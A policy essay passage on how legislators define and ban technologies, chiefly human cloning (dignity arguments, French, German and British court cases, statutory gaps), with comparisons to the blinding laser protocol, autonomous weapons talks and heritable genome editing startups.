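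Defenders of cloning also appeal to reproductive freedom. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the US Supreme Court described a right to decide "whether to bear or beget a child" without unwarranted government intrusion. Daar argues in *The Prospect of Human Cloning* that if cloning became safe and effective, it would be one more way to reproduce, and a ban would substantially infringe a constitutional right. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe warned that banning unconventional ways of creating people merely because they defy nature and tradition may cut a society off from experiments it needs.

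The Council replied that a right to decide whether to have a child does not include a right to have one by any means or to choose what kind of child it will be. Kass points out that communities already forbid polygamy and the sale of babies without violating anyone's basic right to reproduce. He also thinks the principle has no stopping point. Robertson would let parents act to make sure a child is healthy and has "good chances in life", and Kass observes that Marilyn Monroe's looks would improve anyone's chances.

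This reply shows only that reproductive freedom has limits, which hardly anyone denies. To show that cloning exceeds those limits, the Council needs its claim about products and equals, so the argument depends on whether choosing a genome wrongs the child. Steinbock finds none of the objections except safety very persuasive. A reader who shares the Council's view of parenthood will probably disagree with her, and more facts about cloning are unlikely to change either of their minds.

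### Critics and defenders of the concept

Some critics would drop the concept of dignity altogether. Macklin, the bioethicist whom Kass criticised over donor consent, argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept because it means nothing beyond respect for persons and their autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the President's Council in *The New Republic* in 2008. He argued that standards of dignity vary between times and places, that people readily give it up for their health, as when they have a colonoscopy, and that rulers have often imposed their own idea of dignity by force.

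Other critics objected more directly to cloning laws. The British philosopher John Harris thought Kant's rule was too vague a basis for condemning cloning, since parents have always had children partly for their own purposes, such as company or an heir. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, complained that legislators said cloning violates dignity without explaining how. He feared that such laws would lead the public to believe in genetic determinism, which biologists were trying to correct.

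Defenders of dignity have mostly tried to give the word a narrower and clearer meaning. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that societies once reserved for nobles and now give to everyone, which is why modern law forbids degrading punishments even for the worst criminals. The political theorist Michael Rosen defends a right to respectful treatment, which humiliation violates. Both explain well why it is wrong to degrade a prisoner, but neither gives an obvious reason to forbid the birth of a child whose parents want and respect it, unless one also accepts that being made to order lowers a person's rank.

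In a 2008 article on how judges use the term "dignity", the lawyer Christopher McCrudden found a small common core: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the sake of individuals. Beyond that, courts in different countries meant different things by dignity and used it to reach opposite results. McCrudden still saw some use in the concept, because it gave judges a shared language for justifying decisions that depended on local values. Brownsword is more critical in *Human dignity, biolaw, and the basis of moral community*. He argues that the concept as people now contest it "offers no clear guidance to lawmakers", because utilitarians, human rights theorists and those he calls dignitarians each give it a quite different significance.

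Macklin's criticism works best against dignity as empowerment, which does come close to respect for autonomy. It works less well against dignity as constraint, which often requires the opposite of what respect for autonomy would. Critics can argue that dignity as constraint is wrong, but not that it is empty, since courts have used it to decide cases.

### Three court cases

Manuel Wackenheim was a French stuntman 1.17 metres tall who earned his living by letting customers in discotheques throw him. In late 1991 the interior minister told the government's regional representatives to ask mayors to ban the practice as degrading. Wackenheim went to court, and in 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support* reported that judges in Versailles had sided with him. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed that decision in 1995.

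He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, and lost again in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). According to UN News (2002), the Committee found the ban "necessary in order to protect public order", and counted considerations of human dignity as part of public order. It also rejected his discrimination complaint. IOL's *UN cuts short dwarf's war on tossing law* quotes the Committee's explanation that the ban covers only dwarfs because they are the only people anyone is likely to throw.

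Wackenheim said that the real basis of dignity was being able to work, and jobs for dwarfs were scarce in France. On the empowerment view he should have won, but he lost because the authorities treated dignity as a constraint that he could not waive. Inter Gentes' *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* points out how odd it was that the man whose dignity was supposedly at stake brought the challenge, rather than the owner of the club. Authorities can thus use dignity to override a competent adult's consent, but the person they claim to protect may become the ban's most sympathetic opponent.

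Omega, a German company, ran a hall in Bonn where players fired laser devices at sensors on one another's jackets. Everyone had chosen to play, and nobody was hurt. The city authorities banned the game in 1994 because it simulated killing people, which they considered an affront to human dignity. Omega used equipment from a British firm and argued that the ban interfered with the European Union's free market in services. In October 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled for the city, holding that Germany could restrict trade to protect dignity as understood under its own constitution, even though other member states did not share that understanding.

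Omega's case helps anyone drafting a national ban, since the court did not require international agreement about dignity before one country could act on its own view. But it also means the country next door may allow the same thing. The German ban was also broad, because the players were only pretending to kill and the wrong lay in what the game expressed about human life. Governments that accept this reasoning can forbid a great deal, so critics who fear dignity as a tool of censorship have a point.

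The third case concerned real killing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in February 2006. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects to save other people. They rejected the arguments that the passengers were about to die anyway and that people who board an aeroplane silently accept the risk. They also held that if only the attackers were on board, shooting the plane down would not violate their dignity, since they would be answering for their own acts and could end the danger themselves.

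The object formula is at its strongest in this case because the victims existed, they had not consented, and the state proposed to kill them for the benefit of others. The judges did not weigh the lives on the plane against the perhaps far greater number on the ground, because they held that dignity forbids such a calculation. A permanent ban needs a reason like this, which no benefit can override, however large.

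Cloning resembles the airliner case in one respect, since the cloned child, like the passengers, did not consent. But a wanted and healthy child is hard to see as a mere object, and the child would not exist if the ban had worked. If cloning is wrong because of what it expresses about children in general, the better precedent is the laser game case, where judges accepted a local moral standard. A ban on cloning can be lawful on that basis, but countries with different standards have less reason to copy it.

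### The 1997 Commission and the price of each ground

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission tried to avoid all these disputes. After Dolly, President Clinton gave its eighteen members, half of them scientists, ninety days to report on cloning. They heard from religious thinkers who considered cloning a child intrinsically immoral and from others who would allow it in some circumstances. The members could agree only on the danger, so *Recommendations of the Commission* called for a temporary ban, said that "time is an ally", and set out how clinical trials should proceed if Congress ever lifted the ban.

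Kass wrote scathingly that once cloning became safe, the Commission would have offered no agreed reason to object to it. He also doubted that the country needed a federal law solely to protect unborn babies from bodily harm. Steinbock defends the members. She thinks they were too divided to answer the moral questions in the time they had, rather than unwilling to face them. Both are probably right. Safety was the only ground all the members could agree on, and it could not support a lasting ban.

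Steinbock's figures show how a ban on reproductive cloning might lose its safety justification. By one count, 23 percent of live-born cloned animals had defects, a rate she considers far too high for human use. But she also reports serious defects in about 5 percent of children born through assisted reproduction, and few people want to close fertility clinics. She suggests that if researchers could clone chimpanzees with a lower rate than that, it would be hard to keep refusing human trials on safety grounds. Stricter lawmakers could insist on the 2 to 3 percent rate found in ordinary births. Either way, the ban would depend on a defect rate, and researchers would know what rate they had to achieve.

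An expiry date makes this weakness more visible, but it need not end the ban. The Clinton administration's draft bill, preserved in the files of its Domestic Policy Council, told the Commission to report after four and a half years on whether to continue the prohibition. The ETC Group complained that this would pass the moral burden to a new president and a new Congress. Congress never enacted such a clause, but California passed a five-year moratorium on human cloning, due to end on 1 January 2003. Daar records that the state replaced it with a permanent ban in September 2002. This was an easy test of whether a ban can outlast its expiry date, since cloning was still dangerous and unpopular, but the temporary law did keep cloning illegal while legislators decided what to do.

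The President's Council wanted a safety argument against cloning that would hold permanently. It held that the first attempts to clone a child would always be unethical experiments, because animal studies could never reveal the risk to a human child, and the child could not consent. If so, nobody could ever ethically establish that cloning was safe. Steinbock objects that the same reasoning would have ruled out in vitro fertilisation. The Council answered that fertility doctors still join an egg and a sperm, while cloning replaces sexual reproduction. Steinbock grants the difference but does not see why it should make cloning the one technique that nobody can ever test. For someone drafting a ban, the argument is useful mainly for delaying the first trial. It would lose much of its force if someone abroad broke the rule and produced a healthy child.

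A dignity ground would survive that birth, but only if enough people agreed with it. On cloning, the public was easier to convince than the philosophers. Pollsters found strong disapproval after Dolly, and it lasted. In a 2014 Gallup survey cited by The New Atlantis, only marital infidelity ranked lower than cloning. But it is harder to get people to agree on why something is wrong. The members of the President's Council all opposed cloning children, yet they shared only some of the arguments in their own report and disagreed about which mattered most.

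A legislature can pass a ban without settling that disagreement, and most have. But a judge may then find it difficult to decide whether a vague reference to dignity covers an infertile couple, a consenting adult or a body grown without a brain. A drafter can reduce this difficulty by stating in the law whose dignity is at stake, what about the act violates it, and that neither consent nor proof of safety would make the act lawful. Each of these statements will lose some votes, since people who could support the word "dignity" may not support a definition of it.

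## Defining the forbidden act: cloning laws and their gaps

Legislators who agree that cloning is wrong still have to define exactly what they are forbidding. They can forbid a technique, such as nuclear transfer; a purpose, such as cloning to start a pregnancy; a result, such as a child with nearly the same genes as someone else; or a single step, usually the transfer of an embryo to a womb. Cloning laws of all four kinds exist, and all of them have gaps.

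### Technique, purpose, result or step

Michigan's 1998 ban, quoted in a survey of state legislation in The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, defines cloning by technique, as using nuclear transfer from a human body cell "to produce a human embryo". Prosecutors can apply this definition without asking what the researcher wanted the embryo for. But the ban also stops research cloning, and it leaves out every other way of copying a person, including embryo splitting, which the European protocol of the same year did cover. A definition based on technique can also describe the technique slightly wrongly. Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*, point out that Dolly's makers fused a whole body cell with the emptied egg instead of moving a bare nucleus. California's 1997 law defined cloning as "transferring the nucleus from a human cell", so a defence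 lawyer could have argued that it did not cover the method that had prompted the law.

Montana's 2009 law forbids "human cloning intended to result in the gestation or birth of a child" with the same genes as another person, fetus or embryo, which seems to leave research cloning legal. But the ban depends on intent, which is hard to prove and can change. If a scientist cloned an embryo for research and later gave it to a fertility doctor, each would have a defence, because the scientist had no forbidden intention when cloning and the doctor never cloned anything.

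In 2002, California added a ban on creating a human fetus "substantially genetically identical to a previously born human being". The ban is defined by the result, so it covers new techniques as well as existing ones. But under this definition a clinic could copy an embryo or a miscarried fetus, because neither was "previously born". The definition also doesn't apply until the fetal stage, about eight weeks into a pregnancy, when it is too late for the state to prevent much. California reduced both problems by keeping its older ban alongside the new one and letting its health department update the definition.

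Britain's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* banned one step in cloning, making it a crime to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". This rule was easy to understand, but it allowed laboratories to keep cloned embryos, and a secret transfer would have looked like ordinary fertility treatment. The Act also would not have covered an artificial womb, whereas Iowa's law covers any "substitute for a woman's uterus". In another respect, the wording was too broad. *Re-defining the human embryo* describes how scientists have since produced mice by merging two eggs without sperm. A child made that way would have two genetic mothers and would not be a clone, but the Act would have forbidden the pregnancy.

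### Britain's emergency law

The British Parliament passed that Act in a hurry because its previous definition of an embryo had failed in court. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required scientists to get a licence before creating or using an embryo outside the body, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". It also banned one form of cloning outright, replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo.

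The Dolly method did not clearly fit either provision. Researchers start with an unfertilised egg and use no sperm, so on a literal reading the product is not an embryo. They also do not replace an embryo's nucleus, since no embryo exists until the new nucleus is in place.

For several years officials assumed that the Act applied anyway. Soon after Dolly, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the licensing body, announced that human cloning needed a licence and said it would never grant one for treatment. In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that allowed stem cell research and, according to Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain?*, placed cloning squarely under the 1990 Act.

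The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group that opposed all cloning, then asked the court to declare that the Act did not cover cloning, hoping that Parliament would then have to pass a complete ban. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane agreed that without fertilisation there was no embryo for the Act to regulate. The ruling made both reproductive and research cloning legal without a licence. spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) recalls the fear that Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had promised a clone, would come to Britain and start treating British women.

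According to the Department of Health's explanatory notes to the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, the government introduced the bill in the House of Lords on 21 November. The Lords completed their remaining stages on 26 November, the Commons passed it in a single day on 29 November, and it became law on 4 December, only 19 days after the judgment. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. The Alliance had forced Parliament to act, but the new law banned only the transfer to a womb and did not address research cloning.

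The higher courts decided that the old law had applied all along. The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham held that the words about fertilisation set when the Act began to protect an embryo, not how the embryo had to be created. He thought Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos outside the body and that a court should give effect to that purpose. The judges also held that the ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus did not apply, so research cloning was legal with a licence.

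Many people thought the judges had rewritten the Act. According to Pattinson and Kind, most academic commentators thought it did not cover a technique Parliament had not foreseen. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a Progress Educational Trust commentary, criticised the judgement for the opposite reason, arguing that Parliament had criminalised nuclear replacement in 1990 because it wanted to ban cloning altogether. When Pattinson and Kind had 16- and 17-year-olds reargue the case in a mock court, the five student judges split four to one on whether the Act covered cloned embryos.

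The ruling also left smaller gaps. The Act's 14-day limit on growing embryos ran from the mixing of egg and sperm, which never happens in cloning. The Act also required written consent from people who provided eggs or sperm, but not from the person whose body cell was cloned. The regulator had to address both gaps through licence conditions. Courts can make an outdated definition work by reading it in light of the law's purpose, but drafters cannot count on this, since Crane read the same words literally and research cloning went unregulated for two months.

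A new Act in 2008 replaced the emergency law, and the official copy of *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 (repealed)* dates the repeal to 1 October 2009. Nobody may now place in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo". A permitted embryo is made from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes. Center for Genetics and Society's *Loophole in Embryology Bill could allow cloning without new legislation* carried a warning that the bill made the ban easier to lift. If cloning could prevent a certain rare type of genetic disease, ministers could permit it through regulations, with one vote in each House, instead of another Act.

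### Why the United States has no federal ban

Korobkin (2007), in *Stem Cell Research and the Cloning Wars*, found that virtually every American bioethicist, scientist and elected official who spoke about cloning babies opposed it. But research cloning starts with the same technique, so any legal definition of cloning would also determine whether stem cell researchers were committing a crime.

Bills supported mainly by Republicans treated making a cloned embryo for any purpose as cloning, while those supported mainly by Democrats banned only transferring one to a womb. The New Atlantis' *Part Four* records what happened to both sets of bills.

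| Year | Sponsor | What the bill would have banned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Campbell (Republican) | Cloning for any purpose | No vote |
| 1998 | Feinstein (Democrat) | Transfer to a womb, for ten years | No vote |
| 2001 | Weldon (Republican) | Making any cloned embryo | Passed the House 265–162; no Senate vote |
| 2003 | Weldon (Republican) | Making any cloned embryo | Passed the House; no Senate action |
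| 2007 | DeGette (Democrat) | Transfer to a womb | Lost in the House, 204–213 |

Opponents of all cloning voted against DeGette's bill, even though it would have given them half of what they wanted. They objected that the only legal options for a scientist with a cloned embryo would be to freeze it or destroy it. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender said in 2002 that such laws would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Supporters of research would not accept Weldon's ban because they still hoped to get transplant tissue from cloned embryos.

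Representative Brian Kerns tried to get around this in 2001 with a bill against cloning "with the intent of implanting" the product in a uterus. The bill would neither have required nor forbidden scientists to destroy cloned embryos, but it failed too. The two sides also disagreed about vocabulary. Some supporters of research preferred the term "nuclear transplantation to produce stem cells", which The New Atlantis, an opponent of all cloning, describes as a way of avoiding the debate. The United Nations had the same disagreement and settled for ambiguous wording in 2005.

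The federal government has one weaker obstacle to cloning. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration told research review boards that anyone who wanted to clone a human needed its permission. It said it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions", a reason based purely on risk.

State legislatures filled part of the gap. As of 2015, seven states clearly banned cloning for both reproduction and research, and ten banned reproductive cloning but allowed cloning for research. More than half had no cloning law, including Oregon, where Mitalipov's group cloned human embryos in 2013. Louisiana's ban expired in 2003, and the state did not renew it.

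Some state laws are oddly drafted. Massachusetts prohibits "reproductive cloning" without defining it. New Jersey defines cloning as cultivating a cell "through the egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages into a new human individual", so on a literal reading cloning is not complete until the baby is born. Indiana's law is aimed mainly at hospitals and state universities, so a private laboratory might escape it.

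### How many countries ban cloning

Laws abroad also varied. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) examined 30 countries and found no two with identical rules. None permitted reproductive cloning, but seven had no national legislation on it. Seventeen did not allow research cloning, and up to thirteen might have allowed it. Only Belgium and Britain had deliberately legislated to permit it. In several of the others, it seemed legal only because of possible gaps in the wording of the law.

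Newer laws were not always better. Spain's 1988 law covered cloning "in any of the variants or any other procedure" that could produce identical people, so it clearly applied to the Dolly method, which was announced nine years later. Finland's 1999 law still defined an embryo as cells "resulting from fertilisation". It did ban research aimed at cloning a human being, but that ban might not cover cloning an embryo for stem cells. Pattinson and Caulfield thought that courts would usually read such laws broadly, as the British judges had just done.

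A later count, from about 2009, appears in *Live mice and sperm-both from stem cells-create new social and ethical challenges* by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for bans on reproductive cloning. It listed 58 countries with a ban, including 26 of the 30 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The total may not be very different now, since Greely found in 2020 that the laws had changed little in two decades. But these countries may have banned different things, which makes the total less informative.

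### Reprogrammed cells and embryo models

The mice in that title came from reprogrammed cells, which can replace cloned embryos in medicine but also offer another way to make a clone. Denker (2012), in *Time to Reconsider Stem Cell Induction Strategies*, explains the method, tetraploid complementation. Scientists double the chromosomes in the cells of an early mouse embryo, so that each cell has four sets instead of two, and then add stem cells. The doubled cells can form only the placenta and other supporting tissue, and the stem cells form the whole mouse. If the stem cells came from reprogrammed skin cells, the mouse is a clone of the animal that supplied the skin.

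The method does not put a nucleus into an egg, so a ban like Michigan's would not apply. Even a ban on transferring embryos "created otherwise than by fertilisation" might not cover it, because fertilisation produces the embryo that scientists start with. For ethical reasons, nobody has tested the method in humans.

*Cloning Mice and Men* (Kwok, Gates and colleagues, 2010), a paper from a group led by the physician Bernard Lo, proposed a definition that would cover cloning by cellular reprogramming. It would forbid anyone to implant in a human or animal uterus "a totipotent entity that is nearly identical genetically" to a person who exists or has existed. Totipotent means able to develop into a complete organism. The definition names no technique and avoids the word "embryo", and "nearly" allows for the few genes that come from the egg in nuclear transfer. The Center for Genetics and Society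 describes the proposal in *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*.

The weak point is "totipotent". Denker argues that there is no sharp line between totipotent cells and ordinary pluripotent stem cells. To prove that something can become a child, someone would have to put it in a womb and wait, which is what the law is supposed to prevent. (A ban on superintelligence would have a similar problem if it depended on what a system could do before anyone had run it.)

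This matters more now that scientists can grow embryo models, which resemble early embryos but are made from stem cells, without fertilisation or nuclear transfer. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, finds it problematic to regulate these models by their potential, because nobody can be sure what that potential is.

In Britain, embryo models have exposed a gap in the 2008 wording. Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, notes that the law forbids placing "an embryo" in a woman unless it is a permitted one. The regulator currently assumes that models are not embryos. If that is right, a doctor could lawfully place one in a womb, even though it would be a clone of the person whose cell it came from. Jackson doesn't expect anyone to try, because it would be dangerous and a breach of professional duty. Ministers have the power to close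 the gap by extending the legal meaning of "embryo", but they had not done so when Jackson wrote. Doing so would immediately put every laboratory that works on models under the strict rules for embryo research.

Australia's law already covered embryos made without fertilisation. When researchers reported in 2020 that they had made embryo-like structures from reprogrammed cells, the licensing committee stopped further experiments while it considered whether the structures were legally human embryos, and then decided that they were. According to *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells*, the committee issued the first licence in October 2022, for up to 117,010 structures. The law's broad definition covered the new technique, but research that few people would call cloning stopped for about two years.

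Illinois avoided the British mistake by using the word "anything". Its 2008 law forbids transferring to a uterus "anything other than the product of fertilization" of a woman's egg by a man's sperm, if the purpose is to start a pregnancy. This covers embryo models, whether or not they are embryos, and still lets laboratories study them. Without the purpose clause, the law would also forbid contraceptive coils. But a split embryo is still a product of fertilisation, so this wording would not stop a clinic from making twins on purpose. A drafter could add a ban on deliberately starting a pregnancy with a near-copy of another person or embryo, but would then have to decide how many edited genes make a copy into someone new.

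## Banning early: laser weapons, autonomous weapons and heritable genome editing

Most legislators wrote their cloning laws after Dolly had shown them what cloning involved, and the definitions still had gaps. Banning a technology earlier, before it works or before anyone makes money from it, is politically easier, but the ban is harder to draft.

### The case for and against moving early

Before a technology is profitable, no industry defends it and no users would lose it, so a ban has few organised opponents. Scientists also have unusual influence at this stage. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It concludes that politicians and the public tend to defer to what they see as the official scientific view, and that a few prestigious people can shape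 that view because scientific communities are small.

An early ban may also strengthen itself by preventing the work that would make a technology cheaper or show it to be safe. Engineers usually learn to build things cheaply by building a lot of them. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number under construction and slowed the learning. Opponents of geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition has blocked the experiments that might show it.

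The first argument against banning a technology early is that legislators have to define something they have never seen, and the British Parliament's trouble with the word "embryo" shows how badly that can go. They also give up benefits that they cannot yet estimate. And a promise not to do something that nobody can or wants to do is weak evidence of how people will behave once they are tempted. Taboos can also disappear quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts doubts that its own cases are much evidence about resisting temptation, because it is often unclear who could have captured the profits.

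### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). When Sweden and Switzerland tried again with a resolution at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and the few that wanted them opposed it. This account of the conference comes from *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross who took part in the negotiations.

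The Red Cross spent two years consulting laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. Its legal argument against blinding lasers relied on an old rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Defenders of the lasers replied that it was better to be blinded than killed, and many officials found it hard to accept any limit on what an army may do to enemy soldiers in battle.

Laser weapons already existed by 1995. Britain put a dazzling laser on its warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. American troops took two prototypes to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a laser mounted on the M16 rifle that could blind people a kilometre away, in a programme expected to cost $250 million. The ban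 was therefore early only in that it came before mass production.

Doswald-Beck calls the ban on blinding laser weapons the first since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. But one may already have been used. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported the Red Cross's account that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in Kuwait as he looked through a rangefinder.

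The United States was the main obstacle to a ban on blinding lasers. In January 1995 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that the harm a ban would do to legitimate uses of lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, and on 1 September the Pentagon changed its policy. Jan Lodal, a senior official there, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

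The Chinese advertisement had also helped, because it persuaded indifferent governments that the weapons were real and would spread to many armies. On 12 October, the day before the conference formally adopted the protocol, the Pentagon announced that it had cancelled the rifle laser. The Army had ordered the first 20 just over a month earlier.

The conference that banned blinding lasers failed to agree on anti-personnel landmines, its main business. Armies had used landmines for decades but did not yet use or depend on blinding lasers. This difference may help explain the two outcomes, though other disagreements may also have contributed to the deadlock over landmines.

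They also gave up less than the protocol's title implies. The protocol bans only laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, whether or not they have other combat uses.

| Act | Position under the 1995 protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon designed to blind permanently | Forbidden |
| Transferring such a weapon to anyone else | Forbidden |
| Making or storing such a weapon | Legal |
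| Dazzling someone temporarily | Legal |
| Using lasers to measure distance or mark targets | Legal, if the state takes feasible precautions against blinding people |
| Using lasers against optical equipment | Legal, though the limits are disputed |

Ten states wanted to forbid production as well. Four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Britain and the United States also worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges, so the duty to take precautions falls on states rather than on soldiers. Austria's proposal that states consult one another about compliance problems was dropped, mostly for lack of time.

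The protocol's largest gap is its exemption for lasers used against optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental, so the protocol must forbid it. Arkin, however, reads the protocol as protecting only the naked eye.

The first signs of compliance were good. The Americans gave up their rifle laser, although the exemption might have let them keep it, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reports that the protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and a United Nations treaty list reproduced by vLex shows 109 parties. There is little evidence about compliance since then. The protocol doesn't provide for inspections or ban production, so a state could store such weapons without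 breaking it or telling anyone. The encyclopedia entry *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* cites John Marshall's argument that countries went on developing them.

The ban has probably held, because the campaign for it stopped a funded weapon just before production. No known case in cloning is comparable. But demand for the lasers was limited. Even the American commander in Somalia, who received three experimental lasers in January 1995, refused to let his troops dazzle anyone with them.

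### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made the dignity argument against them to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. If so, he reasoned, no level of technical skill could justify using such weapons. An army could answer an objection about risk by arguing that machines would spare more civilians than frightened soldiers do, but that would not answer Heyns's objection.

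His argument has not produced a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which they had added the laser protocol. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for starting formal negotiations. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening them at the meeting in Geneva that November. Russia blocked the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

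ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed both the United States and Russia. Tegmark, who cites cloning as proof that the world can stop a profitable technology, complained that governments had settled for talking about these weapons "for the 14th year".

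Negotiations on laser weapons and autonomous weapons both required consensus, so that rule cannot explain why only laser weapons were banned. The United States could have vetoed the laser protocol and nearly did, but it decided it could do without the weapon. No leading military power has decided the same about autonomous weapons.

The diplomats started early enough. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not adopted them widely. Governments have had more than a decade to act while these weapons were uncommon, and the states developing them have used that time to build more.

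### Heritable genome editing: the law came first

In 1997, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, the parent treaty of the cloning protocol, banned any intervention meant to change the genome of a person's descendants. The first gene-edited babies were born more than twenty years later. After the convention, many countries adopted their own restrictions. Fortune (2025) counts 70 where editing an embryo before implantation is illegal or prevented by limits on funding. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable genome editing.

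A country with no law permitting heritable genome editing may not have a law forbidding it either. South Africa's National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning, but lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition also covers heritable editing. The country's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. At a national meeting in October 2026, the law professor Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive freedom covers editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. The meeting reached no decision.

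In the United States, Congress blocks heritable genome editing through a clause in the Food and Drug Administration's budget. The clause prevents the agency from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission. The clause does not mention dignity, and it lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget.

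### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2018 He Jiankui became the first person known to have broken the rule. He used CRISPR on three embryos, hoping to make the children immune to HIV, and started pregnancies with them, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025). There is no proof that the children are protected. Parents had other ways to keep a child from catching HIV, so many scientists considered the edit an enhancement rather than a treatment.

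No inspector discovered the experiment before the public learned about it from news reports on 26 November 2018, a date given in a reading list from Distillations, a podcast on the history of science. By then the twins had been born, and He was claiming credit for the achievement.

The Chinese authorities charged He with "illegal medical practices", a general offence not written for genome editing, and he served three years in prison. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. The authorities punished He only after the children were born. Their births could not be reversed, and they may pass the change in their DNA to their own children.

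The ban failed to stop He, but it probably made it easier to treat him as an offender rather than a pioneer, because most of the profession already accepted the rule. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and his work did not start a wave of imitators.

### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Seven years later, companies began to say openly that they wanted to do what He had gone to prison for. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR that her company would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions" (Michigan Public, 2025). Undark (2026) reports that the company closed in March 2026 because of what she called "co-founder conflict". She then started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September Origin Genomics was testing its methods on cells in New York.

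Preventive, based in San Francisco, has more money, having raised $30 million. According to Fortune, its backers include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. USC's *Build-A-Baby* lists Altman himself as an investor. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the work is still preclinical and aims only to prevent severe disease. He estimates that editing an embryo would cost about $5,000, according to a blog post by cybertechmag (2025). The same post describes a third company, Bootstrap Bio, as interested in raising intelligence.

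Katherine Long, a journalist who investigated Preventive, told KQED that the company was exploring places outside America to do the work, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. If no country explicitly permits embryo editing, "legal" there presumably means that no law forbids it.

Preventive's search for a site abroad is better evidence that a ban works than anything in the history of cloning. The company has money, trained scientists and a stated interest in making babies, and American law has apparently led it to look elsewhere. But the ban will not have stopped Preventive permanently if it moves to the Emirates.

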